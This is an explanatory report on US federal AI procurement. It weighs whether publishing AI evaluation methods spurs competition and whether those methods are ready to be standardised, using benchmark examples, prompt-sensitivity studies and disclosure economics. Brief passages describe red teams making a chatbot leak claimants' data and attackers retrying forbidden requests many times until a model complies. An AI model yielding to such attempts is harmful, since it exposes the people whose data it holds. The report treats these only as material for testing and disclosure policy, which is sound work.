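# Whether Publishing AI Evaluation Methods Promotes Competition, and Whether Those Methods Are Ready to Be Standardised

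## The two claims and where they come from

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies and need a way to test whether it does what the sellers promise. In the United States, companies that sell AI to federal agencies, and their trade associations, have made two claims about how this testing should work. The publication claim is that making assessment methods public spurs competition and innovation. The prematurity claim is that the science of testing AI is too young for any particular assessment to become a standard.

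The prematurity claim comes from a single sentence in a 2024 letter. The publication claim is harder to trace. Companies mostly imply it, and the organisations that come closest to stating it outright include several that build tests.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and standards

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It may be a trial in the office where staff will use the system, or red teaming, in which testers try to make the system produce harmful or wrong output. A benchmark is a more rigid kind of evaluation, in which evaluators run a fixed set of questions or tasks, called test items, in the same way on different systems and apply a scoring rule to the results.

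An invented benchmark for software that helps staff in a benefits office might include the following item. A family of three earns $2,100 a month. The programme disregards the first $150 of earnings and sets an income limit of $2,000 for a family of that size. Does the family qualify: (A) yes, (B) no, or (C) not enough information? The income that counts is $1,950, so the right answer is A. A system scores one point for A and nothing for any other reply. If the benchmark has 200 items and the system gets 170 right, its score is 85 per cent.

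That number depends on many decisions by the evaluator, such as whether the system may work through the sum in writing before it answers, whether it gets one attempt or the best of three, and whether "yes, they qualify" counts if the letter is missing. It also depends on chance. If the 200 items are a random sample of the questions that staff might ask, a score of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about five points either way, so a rival that scores 82 may be just as good. The evaluation method covers all of this, along with what the benchmark should measure and how its makers chose the items. It is everything another laboratory would need to repeat the test except the items themselves, so an evaluator can publish the method and keep the items secret.

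A standard is an agreed, documented rule for common use, and it may cover anything from vocabulary to a passing score. Burtell and Toner (2024), in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, use drinking water to explain what the more demanding kind requires. To enforce the shared goal of safe water, a regulator has to know what could make water unsafe, how to test for it and which results to accept. Working this out took researchers and engineers decades, and the US Environmental Protection Agency now keeps a list of contaminants, each with detection methods and a permitted concentration. For AI, Burtell and Toner found many terms for the goal and many tools, but no agreement on which method to use when or what result is good enough. The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement institute, describes trustworthy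 AI with eleven adjectives, and a companion playbook links to dozens of tools.

### How a federal agency buys software

A purchase begins with a need and some market research. During that research, agencies can ask for demonstrations and compare products, as the trade association SIIA noted in its *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2024). The agency then issues a solicitation, a document that describes what it wants and how it will choose. Vendors respond with offers, usually a written proposal or quotation with a price. The purchasing office compares the offers against the criteria in the solicitation, and the agency awards a contract. Agencies can also order from shared contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for the whole government.

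Officials also use "evaluation" to mean the comparison of competing offers. A purchasing office can evaluate bids without running any AI system, by reading proposals, comparing prices and checking how vendors performed on earlier contracts. AI evaluation may be used at several stages of a purchase. The agency can require a minimum score in the solicitation, a vendor can cite benchmark results in its offer, the purchasing office can test the finalists itself, and the agency can test again after the award.

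Written offers alone have become a weaker guide to choosing a vendor. The Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)* (2026) warns that generative AI can draft most of a vendor's proposal. The government also now makes more purchases in several phases, which often let vendors start with a short written response. This lowers the barriers to entry, but the department reports an overwhelming increase in poor submissions from firms that just hope to be included.

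### OMB's question and the Chamber's answer

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing and AI policy for federal agencies. On 29 March 2024 it published a request for information in the Federal Register (2024), with ten questions on the responsible procurement of AI and a month to answer them. An executive order had directed OMB to develop an "initial means" of bringing AI contracts into line with its new policy on agencies' use of AI, and OMB planned to use the answers in that work. It later issued the "initial means" as a memorandum, which includes requirements specific to models and data.

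In Question 3, OMB asked, "Should the Federal Government standardize assessments for the benefits and trade-offs between in ..."

This question is about a buyer's choice among building an AI system, commissioning one, licensing one and using a service. Assessing those options would presumably mean weighing cost, staffing and control. *A Call for Public Input on AI Procurement*, by the law firm Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt, likewise describes the question as one about the benefits of different approaches to AI development. OMB asked about tests of AI systems elsewhere, in Question 4 on performance metrics and Question 6 on which parts of testing belong to the vendor and which to the agency.

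The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a lobby group for American business, replied on 29 April. Under Question 3, it wrote that the science of evaluating models was still developing and that it "would be premature to standardize a specific assessment". This answer addressed model testing, which OMB had not asked about there, and did not compare in-house development with contracting.

The mismatch makes the sentence weaker evidence for the claim. OMB had not proposed a particular test of models in Question 3, so the Chamber was not objecting to a concrete proposal, and it gave no example of a failed test or a premature standard. The claim may still be right, but its best-documented source is an assertion in a letter in which the Chamber complained that 30 days allowed only "limited feedback", so the argument for it has to come from elsewhere.

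The Chamber also supported standards. In the same answer it told agencies that they "must embrace internationally aligned standards" as the foundation of their assessments, on which a market for innovation could develop. It referred to the guides it had named under Question 1: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standards ISO 42001 and ISO 23894, and the safety benchmarks of MLCommons. The two ISO documents deal with how an organisation manages its AI work and the risks that come with it, and neither prescribes a test of a model. The MLCommons benchmarks, however, are tests. MLCommons is a consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, including leading companies, and it describes its products as "industry-standard benchmarks". The Chamber's letter therefore recommended a particular set of tests as a guide while advising against making any particular test the standard.

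The two positions are consistent if the Chamber objected to a single compulsory test and not to common rules in general. Its later conduct supports that reading. When NIST outlined a general standard for testing AI, Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, welcomed the effort, backed voluntary standards that industry develops by consensus, and asked NIST to make red teaming central to the document. The Chamber's alternative to a standard test, which it proposed to OMB, was documentation of the vendor's intended use for the system, known inappropriate uses, known risks, and advice to deployers and users on managing them. Vendors would check their own systems against existing safety standards, and agencies would assess the intended use.

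Many outside the Chamber share its premise. Burtell and Toner, writing the day before OMB's request appeared in print, described the science as "still in its infancy". In 2026 NIST, asking for comments on draft guidance for automated benchmarks, wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The disagreement is over what to do about it. The Chamber had advised holding back, whereas Burtell and Toner concluded that government needs stronger and more standardised tools, though not a single universal set of tests, and that Congress should fund the research. The AI company Anthropic had made a similar argument a year earlier in *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023). It observed that the field lacked widely agreed methods for measuring risk, and gave this as a reason to fund NIST to refine measurement techniques and "standardize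 them across the field".

### Who says that publication spurs competition

In Question 2, OMB asked how to promote competition and attract new entrants, so the publication claim would most naturally appear in the answers. The Chamber's own answer covered modernising old systems, taking stock of agencies' data, making systems work together and giving agencies access to commercial cloud computing, but not publishing test methods. Other respondents proposed different remedies. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that advises the government, suggested Other Transaction authority, a more flexible form of contracting. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used its *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* to propose voluntary standard contract terms and a single website for federal AI contracts. OpenPolicy (2024), which works with start-ups, wanted better measurement of risk, a unified approach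 to testing and a more diverse supply of products, but did not argue that publishing the methods would bring in new suppliers. SIIA supported transparency in procurement so long as agencies protect sensitive information, but did not mention transparency's effect on competition.

People who did ask for openness in evaluation often had reasons other than competition. *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (Stanford HAI, 2024), a submission by academics to the US government's AI Safety Institute, urged developers to make their evaluations reproducible so that outsiders could replicate and verify the results. This argument is about trust and would apply even in a market with one supplier.

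The clearest statement by a company predates OMB's request. Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), a memo to Congress, asked for 22 more staff positions and $15 million more for NIST's AI work. It proposed that NIST run a central testbed for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers would join voluntarily. Anthropic modelled the proposal on the Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which NIST runs companies' face-recognition software on common sets of images and reports how each performs. It called that test a "proof point" that testbeds can improve safety and also "promote innovation as developers compete to build better technology".

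This does not fully support the publication claim. Anthropic was arguing for a shared, independent test, and publishing the scores from such a test can increase competition even if outsiders know little about the method. The memo also gave no figures on how many firms entered the face-recognition market or how fast accuracy improved because of the test. NIST has since moved in the direction Anthropic wanted. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme of standardised, independent evaluations on blind data, meaning test items that developers have not seen.

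The most explicit version of the claim from a trade association is recent, and it argues that secrecy about methods helps to reduce competition. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, commented on a draft GSA contract clause that would let the government test contractors' language models by methods it need not disclose. It argued that two provisions, one on undisclosed methods and one on termination, together "decrease competition in the LLM industry". A firm that does not know how the government will judge its model cannot tell whether it complies, and under the draft it might have to pay the costs of decommissioning if it fails. It will therefore raise its price to cover the risk or decide not to bid. Small firms suffer most because they often lack the legal departments to interpret vague terms. The association asked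 GSA to share its methods, or at least a high-level description of them that is fixed when the parties sign, presenting this as a way to encourage American innovation.

The reasoning is plausible, but the association did not separate the effect of secrecy from that of the termination terms. A contractor given ample time to fix problems might tolerate an undisclosed test. Larger firms' representatives made related complaints. The Business Software Alliance (2026), commenting on the same draft, asked for publicly documented tests instead of secret ones. In April, Richards (2026) had warned on the Chamber's behalf, in *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause*, that an earlier draft of the clause might limit competition.

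TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, argued from the customer's perspective. It asked NIST for a library of mathematically defined metrics that developers, regulators and customers could use to compare AI systems and vendors "in a meaningful way". Organisations would choose the metrics that suited them. TechNet expected NIST's standards work to spur AI development, but left readers to infer that easier comparison would increase competition. It also saw an "urgent need for a standardized approach" to testing while praising NIST for not mandating prescriptive methods, much as the Chamber's letter did.

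The broadest claims come from organisations that make benchmarks or help to make them. The chip designer Arm, which works with MLCommons, described standard benchmarks as a way to accelerate innovation in *Why Standard Benchmarks Matter to AI Innovation*, and said that buyers used the results in purchasing decisions worth a billion dollars. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI tests, wrote in *Benchmarks Matter* (2025) that benchmarks speed up progress and that the way people evaluate models shapes investment, government procurement and international competition. Both organisations have first-hand knowledge of the field, and both benefit when others take benchmarks seriously. They were also praising benchmarks in general, and a benchmark can be influential even if its method is not fully published.

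### The claims as theses

Put so that evidence can count for or against them, the two claims are these:

1. When those who evaluate AI systems publish their evaluation methods, more suppliers compete, or compete harder, and products improve faster than they would if the methods stayed private.
2. The science of AI evaluation is not yet good enough to justify making any specific assessment a standard, so a government that did so now would probably fix on a poor one and find it costly to leave.

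Thesis 1 is a causal claim, and its advocates propose different mechanisms. Anthropic pointed to developers trying to get better results, TechNet to customers comparing vendors, and the Association for Competitive Technology to small firms being able to judge a contract before they sign it. Evidence for one mechanism does little to support the others. Thesis 2 combines a judgement about the state of a science with a judgement about the harm of acting too soon. A reader can accept the first and reject the second, as Burtell and Toner in effect did.

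Vendors would benefit from both theses. They would know how the government means to judge them, and no compulsory test would bind them. They would also keep considerable influence over the evidence, since under the Chamber's scheme they test their own systems against safety standards. Thesis 1 matters more to new entrants than to established suppliers. In testimony on federal AI purchasing, Vanderbilt University (2024) warned that government contracts could entrench already powerful companies, though the remedies it drew from OMB's draft guidance were interoperability and limits on vendors favouring their own products. Figures that the Center for Data Innovation took from a 2021 GSA report suggest that unfamiliar tests are at most one barrier among several. About 87 per cent of federal contracts for robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks, went to companies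 in Virginia and New York, and the think tank attributed this to their knowledge of how federal contracting works.

Firms that sell testing also have an interest. Carahsoft's *Scale AI GenAI Platform and Advanced Test & Evaluation Capabilities Now Available* (2026) announced that agencies could buy Scale AI's evaluation services through a GSA contract. An official standard could increase that business or shift it to whoever owns the chosen test.

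A bad standard would steer every agency purchase towards the wrong product, but without a standard, individual officials have to decide for themselves how reliable or fair a system must be. In March 2026, GSA and NIST announced that they would work together to develop clearer and more consistent tests for AI that agencies are about to adopt. The people affected by these systems have no part in the bidding. Burtell and Toner cite MiDAS, an automated system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Some of them went bankrupt or lost their homes.

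## What can be published about an evaluation, by whom and for whom

The claim that publication promotes competition is about evaluation methods, but people who ask for "transparency" in AI testing may want something else, such as the scores or the questions. A vendor can publish one of these and keep the rest secret.

### Four things to disclose

With the invented benefits-office benchmark, an evaluator or buyer could disclose four things:

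- The criteria are the qualities on which someone will judge the software, and any result that counts as good enough. The office might want at least 80 per cent of eligibility questions answered correctly and no leaks of claimants' data.
- The evaluation method includes the instructions that the system receives, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.
- The test items are the 200 questions with their answers.
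- The results may be a single score or a record of every reply.

Information about an evaluation may come from the developer, an evaluator independent of the developer, or the government buyer. These roles can overlap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, is an independent evaluator when it assesses a company's model, but its work with GSA brings it closer to the buyer.

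The audience may be the buyer alone, the vendor's competitors or the public. Anything public reaches competitors too, but an agency can also brief all the bidders, and only them, under a confidentiality agreement.

The table gives an example of each combination that matters to the two claims. Two of the examples are real tests by NIST. In one, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and described the benchmarks and set-up, though it also drew on scores that Z.ai had reported. The other is NIST's programme of tests on blind data, which is starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

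| Who discloses | What | To whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Results only | Public | A vendor announces a score of 85 per cent and gives no details of the test |
| Developer | Method and results | Buyer alone | A vendor hands over its test records because an agency requests them |
| Developer | Method and results | Public | A vendor releases the code and instructions behind its score, so rivals can repeat the test |
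| Independent evaluator | Method and results | Public | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| Independent evaluator | Results, but not test items | Competitors taking part | The NIST programme that Bordoloi described |
| Independent evaluator | Test items | Public | A university posts all 200 questions and answers online |
| Independent evaluator | Method of an attack | Buyer alone | A red team shows an agency the exact wording that made a chatbot reveal claimants' data |
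| Government buyer | Criteria | Public | A solicitation asks for 80 per cent accuracy without naming a test |
| Government buyer | Method | Competitors | An agency explains its test to all bidders in confidence |
| Government buyer | Results | Public | An agency publishes the finalists' scores after the award |

### A score without the test behind it

Suppose the benefits office is choosing between two products, Alder and Birch. Alder's vendor reports a score of 85 per cent on the benchmark and Birch's vendor reports 82. Neither vendor publishes its prompts, the number of attempts or the scoring rule. Even leaving aside the margin of error, correcting for a difference in any one of these could put Birch ahead.

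A prompt is the written instruction that a system receives with each question. Alder's vendor might have tried 20 prompts and reported the best score, while Birch's vendor used the plainest prompt. With that plain prompt, Alder might score five points lower, at 80, which would put it behind Birch.

Experiments often find effects of this kind. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested six models and found that the best-performing prompt changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini on one of them, although o3 Mini stayed first overall. On three benchmarks, a small model, Qwen3 4B, slightly beat one about 18 times its size, which would interest a buyer paying more for the larger model.

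A vendor that runs all the tests for its own comparison chart can change the ranking by choosing which prompt each model gets. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) covers embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search or compare it. When the researchers gave one model its best prompt and left the others on their defaults, that model rose from fifth place to third. When they also gave the others their worst prompts, they could put any model in the study first.

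In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by about 14 per cent of the distance between the best and worst models. Strong models still stayed ahead of weak ones, but models in the middle with nearly equal scores changed places. Knowing the prompts therefore matters most to an office that has narrowed its choice to a few similar models.

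The number of attempts allowed per question can matter just as much. Suppose Alder always answers 142 of the 200 questions correctly, gets 32 right half the time and always fails the other 26. With one attempt per question, it should get about 142 + 16 = 158 right, or 79 per cent. If its vendor allowed three attempts and counted any success, Alder's chance of passing each uncertain question would be 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. It should then get about 28 of those 32, for a total of 170, the advertised 85 per cent. If Birch's score came from one attempt per question, Birch is the better product for this office, because a caseworker who does not know the answer cannot tell which of three answers is right.

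A realistic test of security may require many attempts at each request. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's federal innovation department, ISED, distinguished a single trial from cases in which users ask the same thing in hundreds of ways to get a forbidden answer. Suppose one model, Alder, complies with any forbidden request on a random 1 per cent of attempts, while another, Birch, always complies with 3 per cent of forbidden requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, Alder looks safer because it refuses 99 per cent of requests and Birch refuses 97 per cent. An attacker who tries each request 100 times would get forbidden answers from Alder on about 63 per cent of requests, but from Birch on only 3 per cent.

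The scoring rule could also reverse the ranking. Birch may have answered ten questions with "yes, they qualify" but not the letter, and lost the point each time. If so, a rule that accepted those answers would raise Birch from 164 correct answers to 174, or 87 per cent, while Alder, which always gives the letter, would stay at 85 per cent.

For longer answers, evaluators often use another AI model as the judge, and the judge's instructions become part of the scoring rule. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models under each of five wordings of those instructions. Models changed rank in 43.3 per cent of the comparisons between wordings for factual answers, but never for one set of conversations. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a milder effect. Across 12 wordings, the safest and least safe of six models kept their places,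 and the swaps were mostly among those in between.

Real scores have differed by more than Alder's and Birch's. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65 per cent for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The research group Epoch AI ran the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55 per cent. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often do not report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary.

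The benefits office needs the evaluation method to be published. With only the criteria and the test items, it could know the pass mark and read all 200 questions but not find out how many attempts Alder had. Question-by-question results from both vendors would also help, because the office could see where the products differ on the same items and often compare them more precisely than with headline scores alone.

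### What developers disclose now

Large developers usually publish results but leave out much of the method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about their flagship models. Twelve had published capability test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. No company had disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test items. Only four had published risk test results when they released the model, and only IBM had made such a test repeatable. Wan and colleagues see a commercial reason to report capabilities more than risks, since good capability scores help sell a model while reports of its risks may invite lawsuits.

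The average company scored about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the team had made some requirements stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. More important for government buyers, the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other organisations. They may have scored well because such customers ask more questions. But all three also prepared their own reports for the index, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that did so scored considerably higher.

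The index covers models that were current in May 2025, and newer reviews have found similar gaps. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews the document Anthropic published with two of its 2026 models. It reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, though it still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did. Products built on top of models are often worse documented. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 25 of 30 AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no data from third-party testing.

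Some unpublished information may still reach governments or customers. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), developers increasingly share information privately, and recent laws and voluntary commitments focus on this kind of disclosure. This can help an agency, but not a start-up deciding whether it could beat the incumbent.

### Two proposals for better reporting

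*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for reporting results, based on a review of earlier recommendations and interviews with practitioners. An evaluation card combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model, so that readers can trace a score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis.

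The card then alerts readers to four possible problems:

- settings that someone would need to repeat the test are missing;
- the benchmark's documentation is incomplete;
- only the developer has reported the score;
- scores from different set-ups or organisations disagree.

Researchers can see which settings are missing, while officials get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The benefits office would have seen that warning beside both Alder and Birch.

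Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 published results. In 96.5 per cent of cases, where a case is one model's result on one measure of one benchmark, at least one basic setting was missing, usually the temperature or the maximum length of a reply. This is a strict test, and because the results came from a shared database, some settings counted as missing may have been published in a paper's appendix. A more informative comparison covers models that a developer and an outsider had both tested on the same benchmark. The developers had supplied none of the basic settings, and the outsiders had supplied about 17 per cent of them.

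Outside checks are also rare. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. In 181 cases, several organisations had measured the same thing, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the team's 5 per cent threshold. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of those differences could be random.

ISED wrote its guidance for anyone who evaluates AI, including developers and government agencies. ISED recommends that they disclose as much as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state what the evaluation is for, how they ran it, which version of the system they tested and with which settings, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest. If they used an AI judge, they should give its version and prompt. An evaluator who followed this advice would have supplied every detail missing from the contest between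 Alder and Birch.

ISED also advises withholding dangerous content (such as questions about making weapons), techniques for breaking a model's safeguards, and enough of the test items to limit contamination. Evaluators can share more with governments and other trusted bodies than with the public, and a developer may need the full details of its own system's weaknesses. Competitors are not a separate audience and get what the public gets, so the guidance does not settle how much an agency should tell rival bidders about its own test.

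### A published method is not yet a standard

A method can be public and still be used by only one firm. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements. Of those 146, 89 appeared in a single release. The other 57 appeared in several releases by the same developer, where they could show progress over its earlier models but not over its rivals.

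The figure of 63.2 per cent is a share of benchmarks, not of scores or announcements, so a benchmark that one company mentioned once counts as much as AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that featured in nearly half the announcements studied. About three-quarters of the announcements included at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which gave buyers some shared basis for comparison. Baack and colleagues left out technical documents, in which a rival may have reported the same benchmark. The figure also does not measure secrecy, because a developer could publish every detail of a test and it would still be among the 146 if no other company highlighted it. The developers had helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

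Even a widely used public test can leave buyers unsure what it measures. LiveCodeBench was the third most popular benchmark in the study. Its makers describe it as a test of coding, but developers presented it that way only 53.7 per cent of the time. Some called it a test of reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

A test can be standard but confidential. Under the draft GSA clause that the Association for Competitive Technology criticised, the government could run the same undisclosed test on every contractor's model. Officials could compare the scores, but contractors could not prepare for the test or check whether it was fair. If an agency instead let each vendor choose its own test and required all vendors to publish their methods, anyone could check a vendor's work, but the scores might not be comparable.

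Reuel and colleagues propose standardising the reporting and leaving the choice of test open. Their cards flag missing information and set no pass mark. ISED expects evaluators to use reporting templates more, including one from CAISI, but wants the templates to stay flexible because rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation. A shared reporting form would not conflict with the Chamber of Commerce's objection, which was to a standard test.

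## The argument that published evaluation methods promote competition

Reporting methods in a common format takes effort, and companies seldom explain how the effort would lead to more competition. The argument needs four premises:

1. Buyers cannot judge the quality of an AI system unaided.
2. A published evaluation method lets them compare systems.
3. Sellers respond to the comparison by improving their products.
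4. New entrants gain at least as much as established firms do.

If newcomers gain less than established firms, AI systems could get better while the same few companies keep the market.

### What buyers can find out for themselves

Economists call something a credence good if buyers struggle to judge its quality even after they have used it. Surgery is a common example, and software that answers questions about eligibility for benefits is similar in some ways. A caseworker who relies on it will miss many of its mistakes, and a family that wrongly loses its benefits may never appeal.

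Buyers in such markets fall back on brands, experience and warranties. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, explains why these are rarely enough. Buyers often cannot trace a failure to a defect in the product. Experience helps little with things people seldom buy, and few sellers offer warranties on professional services.

A government agency is better placed than an individual shopper to compare AI products, because it can consult other agencies and try the finalists on its own cases. Those trials will probably be more informative than any public benchmark. But they take staff time, and a small agency might be able to try only two or three products out of dozens, so it needs outside information most when it draws up the shortlist.

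Publishing an evaluation method helps competition only if someone uses it. Few purchasing officers will rerun a benchmark or notice that a vendor allowed three attempts per question, but they may not have to. Rival vendors have an incentive to point out a flattering set-up, and a specialist reviewer can check a test once for many buyers. Dranove and Jin count a seller's own statements as quality disclosure only if others can verify them. By that definition, the 85 per cent that Alder's vendor reported to the benefits office does not count as disclosure until the vendor says how it ran the test.

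### Why good sellers might volunteer proof

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal their quality without a law requiring it. Suppose that products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, each seller knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody proves anything, buyers expect the average and pay 50. Every seller above 50 can then get a higher price by proving its quality. Once those sellers have done so, buyers know that the rest are below 50 and pay them 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing, which lowers the price for the rest to 12.5. This continues until every seller except the worst has disclosed.

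Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, governments could leave publication to the market, but most large developers still omit much of their evaluation methods from what they publish.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several look doubtful for AI. The result assumes that quality has a single dimension, but one model may be better at summarising case files and another at arithmetic. It assumes that sellers know the quality of their products, but developers of general-purpose models know this only in part. It also assumes that all buyers want the same thing and that they suspect the worst of any seller that discloses nothing.

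That last assumption probably matters a great deal. Developers could state the prompt and the number of attempts with almost no effort or expense, yet many leave them out. Either customers do not penalise the omission, or developers see some other drawback to disclosure, such as helping rivals. An agency could penalise the omission by announcing that it will disregard any score reported without its method.

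Two competitors may also both prefer to keep their quality private, as in a model Dranove and Jin describe, where disclosure is free but would start a price war.

### When proof costs money

Boyan Jovanovic added the cost of proof to the theory in 1982. Call the cost *c*. A seller of quality *q* who proves it keeps *q* − *c*. If all sellers below some threshold *t* stay silent, their average quality is *t*/2, and that is what buyers pay them. A seller exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

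*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

If proving quality costs 10, sellers of quality below 20 stay silent. A silent seller gets 10. A seller of quality 30 does better by proving it, which leaves 20 after the cost, but a seller of quality 15 would be left with only 5. If the cost falls to 1, only sellers below 2 stay silent. If it rises to 50, even the best seller gains nothing from proof.

Publishing an evaluation method can lower the cost of proving a product to customers. A vendor can run a published test itself, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat it, so the vendor may not have to pay an outside laboratory to design and run a test that customers will trust. The saving is greater if many customers accept the same test, because a vendor that faces ten agencies with ten different tests has to prove itself ten times. Publishing a method does not by itself bring about that agreement.

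Cheap tests matter most to small vendors, because a test costs the same however many copies a vendor sells. Suppose testing costs a large vendor 2 per copy, and costs a small vendor with a tenth of the sales 20 per copy. Both have a product of quality 35. The large vendor proves its quality, sells the product for 35 and keeps 33. If buyers judge small vendors as a group, those with quality below 40 all stay silent, and buyers pay them 20 per copy. The small vendor therefore stays silent, because it would keep only 15 if it proved its quality. If the test were ten times cheaper, both vendors would prove their quality, and the small one would keep 33 and the large one 34.8.

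An expensive test can leave a good small firm worse off than no test. With no test, buyers would have paid both of these vendors 50, the average for the whole market. In Creane, Jeitschko and Sim's analysis of certification, the average quality of the uncertified group falls when the firms that can afford a certificate leave it, and this can drive some high-quality producers out of the market. They found that costly certification can reduce overall welfare even though it gives buyers accurate information.

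Jovanovic also showed that if cost is the only reason for silence, a law requiring disclosure wastes money. With 100 sellers spread evenly over the range and a disclosure cost of 10 each, the 20 who stay silent receive about 200 between them. If a law made them all prove their quality, buyers would pay some more and others less, but the total would still be about 200, and the tests would use up all of it. Society gains only if the information changes something besides prices. For example, buyers might choose products that suit them better, sellers might improve, or the worst sellers might leave.

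Sellers can aim for a better result only if they know how the test will be scored. In another model that Dranove and Jin review, buyers can learn more from ratings if the certifier commits to its criteria before sellers decide how much to invest in quality. This supports publishing the method in advance, as the Association for Competitive Technology wanted GSA to do, and not just the scores afterwards.

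However, a rule that firms must publish everything they find could discourage them from testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. An AI developer could likewise avoid testing for a risk it would rather not report. The danger is smaller if the rule covers only the method behind scores the developer has chosen to announce.

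Better comparison can raise or lower prices. Suppose agencies assume that a famous company's chatbot is worth $20 a month more per user than a start-up's. If a public test shows that the two are equally good, the famous company can no longer charge the extra $20. But if agencies had assumed the two were equally good and bought the cheaper one, a test showing that one is better would let its maker raise the price.

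### Restaurants, hospitals and cars

On 16 January 1998, two months after a television report showed dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a grade based on their latest hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Each city in the county decided whether restaurants had to display the card, and cities adopted the rule at different times. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compares inspection scores before and after the change and uses tax records to track individual restaurants' revenue.

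Hygiene scores rose by 5.3 per cent where restaurants had to display their grade cards and by 3.9 per cent where display was voluntary. The small difference fits the theory of unravelling, although restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory. Customers responded to the cards. Before 1998, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. With compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and by about 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C.

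Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie examined hospital admissions for foodborne illness, and reported that the cards had cut them by 20 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the evidence does not support this result. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, a year before the original data started. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

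Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of southern California, and suggested that the benefits of the cards might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, pointed out that this would mean that cards in Los Angeles windows had protected diners across ten counties almost at once. The outbreak is the better explanation. Investigators traced much of it to one large egg ranch that supplied the region, and reforms to egg production followed.

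The evidence from New York City is more encouraging. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), salmonella infections there fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after the city introduced letter grades, compared with the five years before. But like the Los Angeles study, this compares one city with its surroundings, and something else may have changed in the city at the same time.

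Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers in Los Angeles responded to the grades. But without the illness figures, it is much less certain that kitchens became cleaner.

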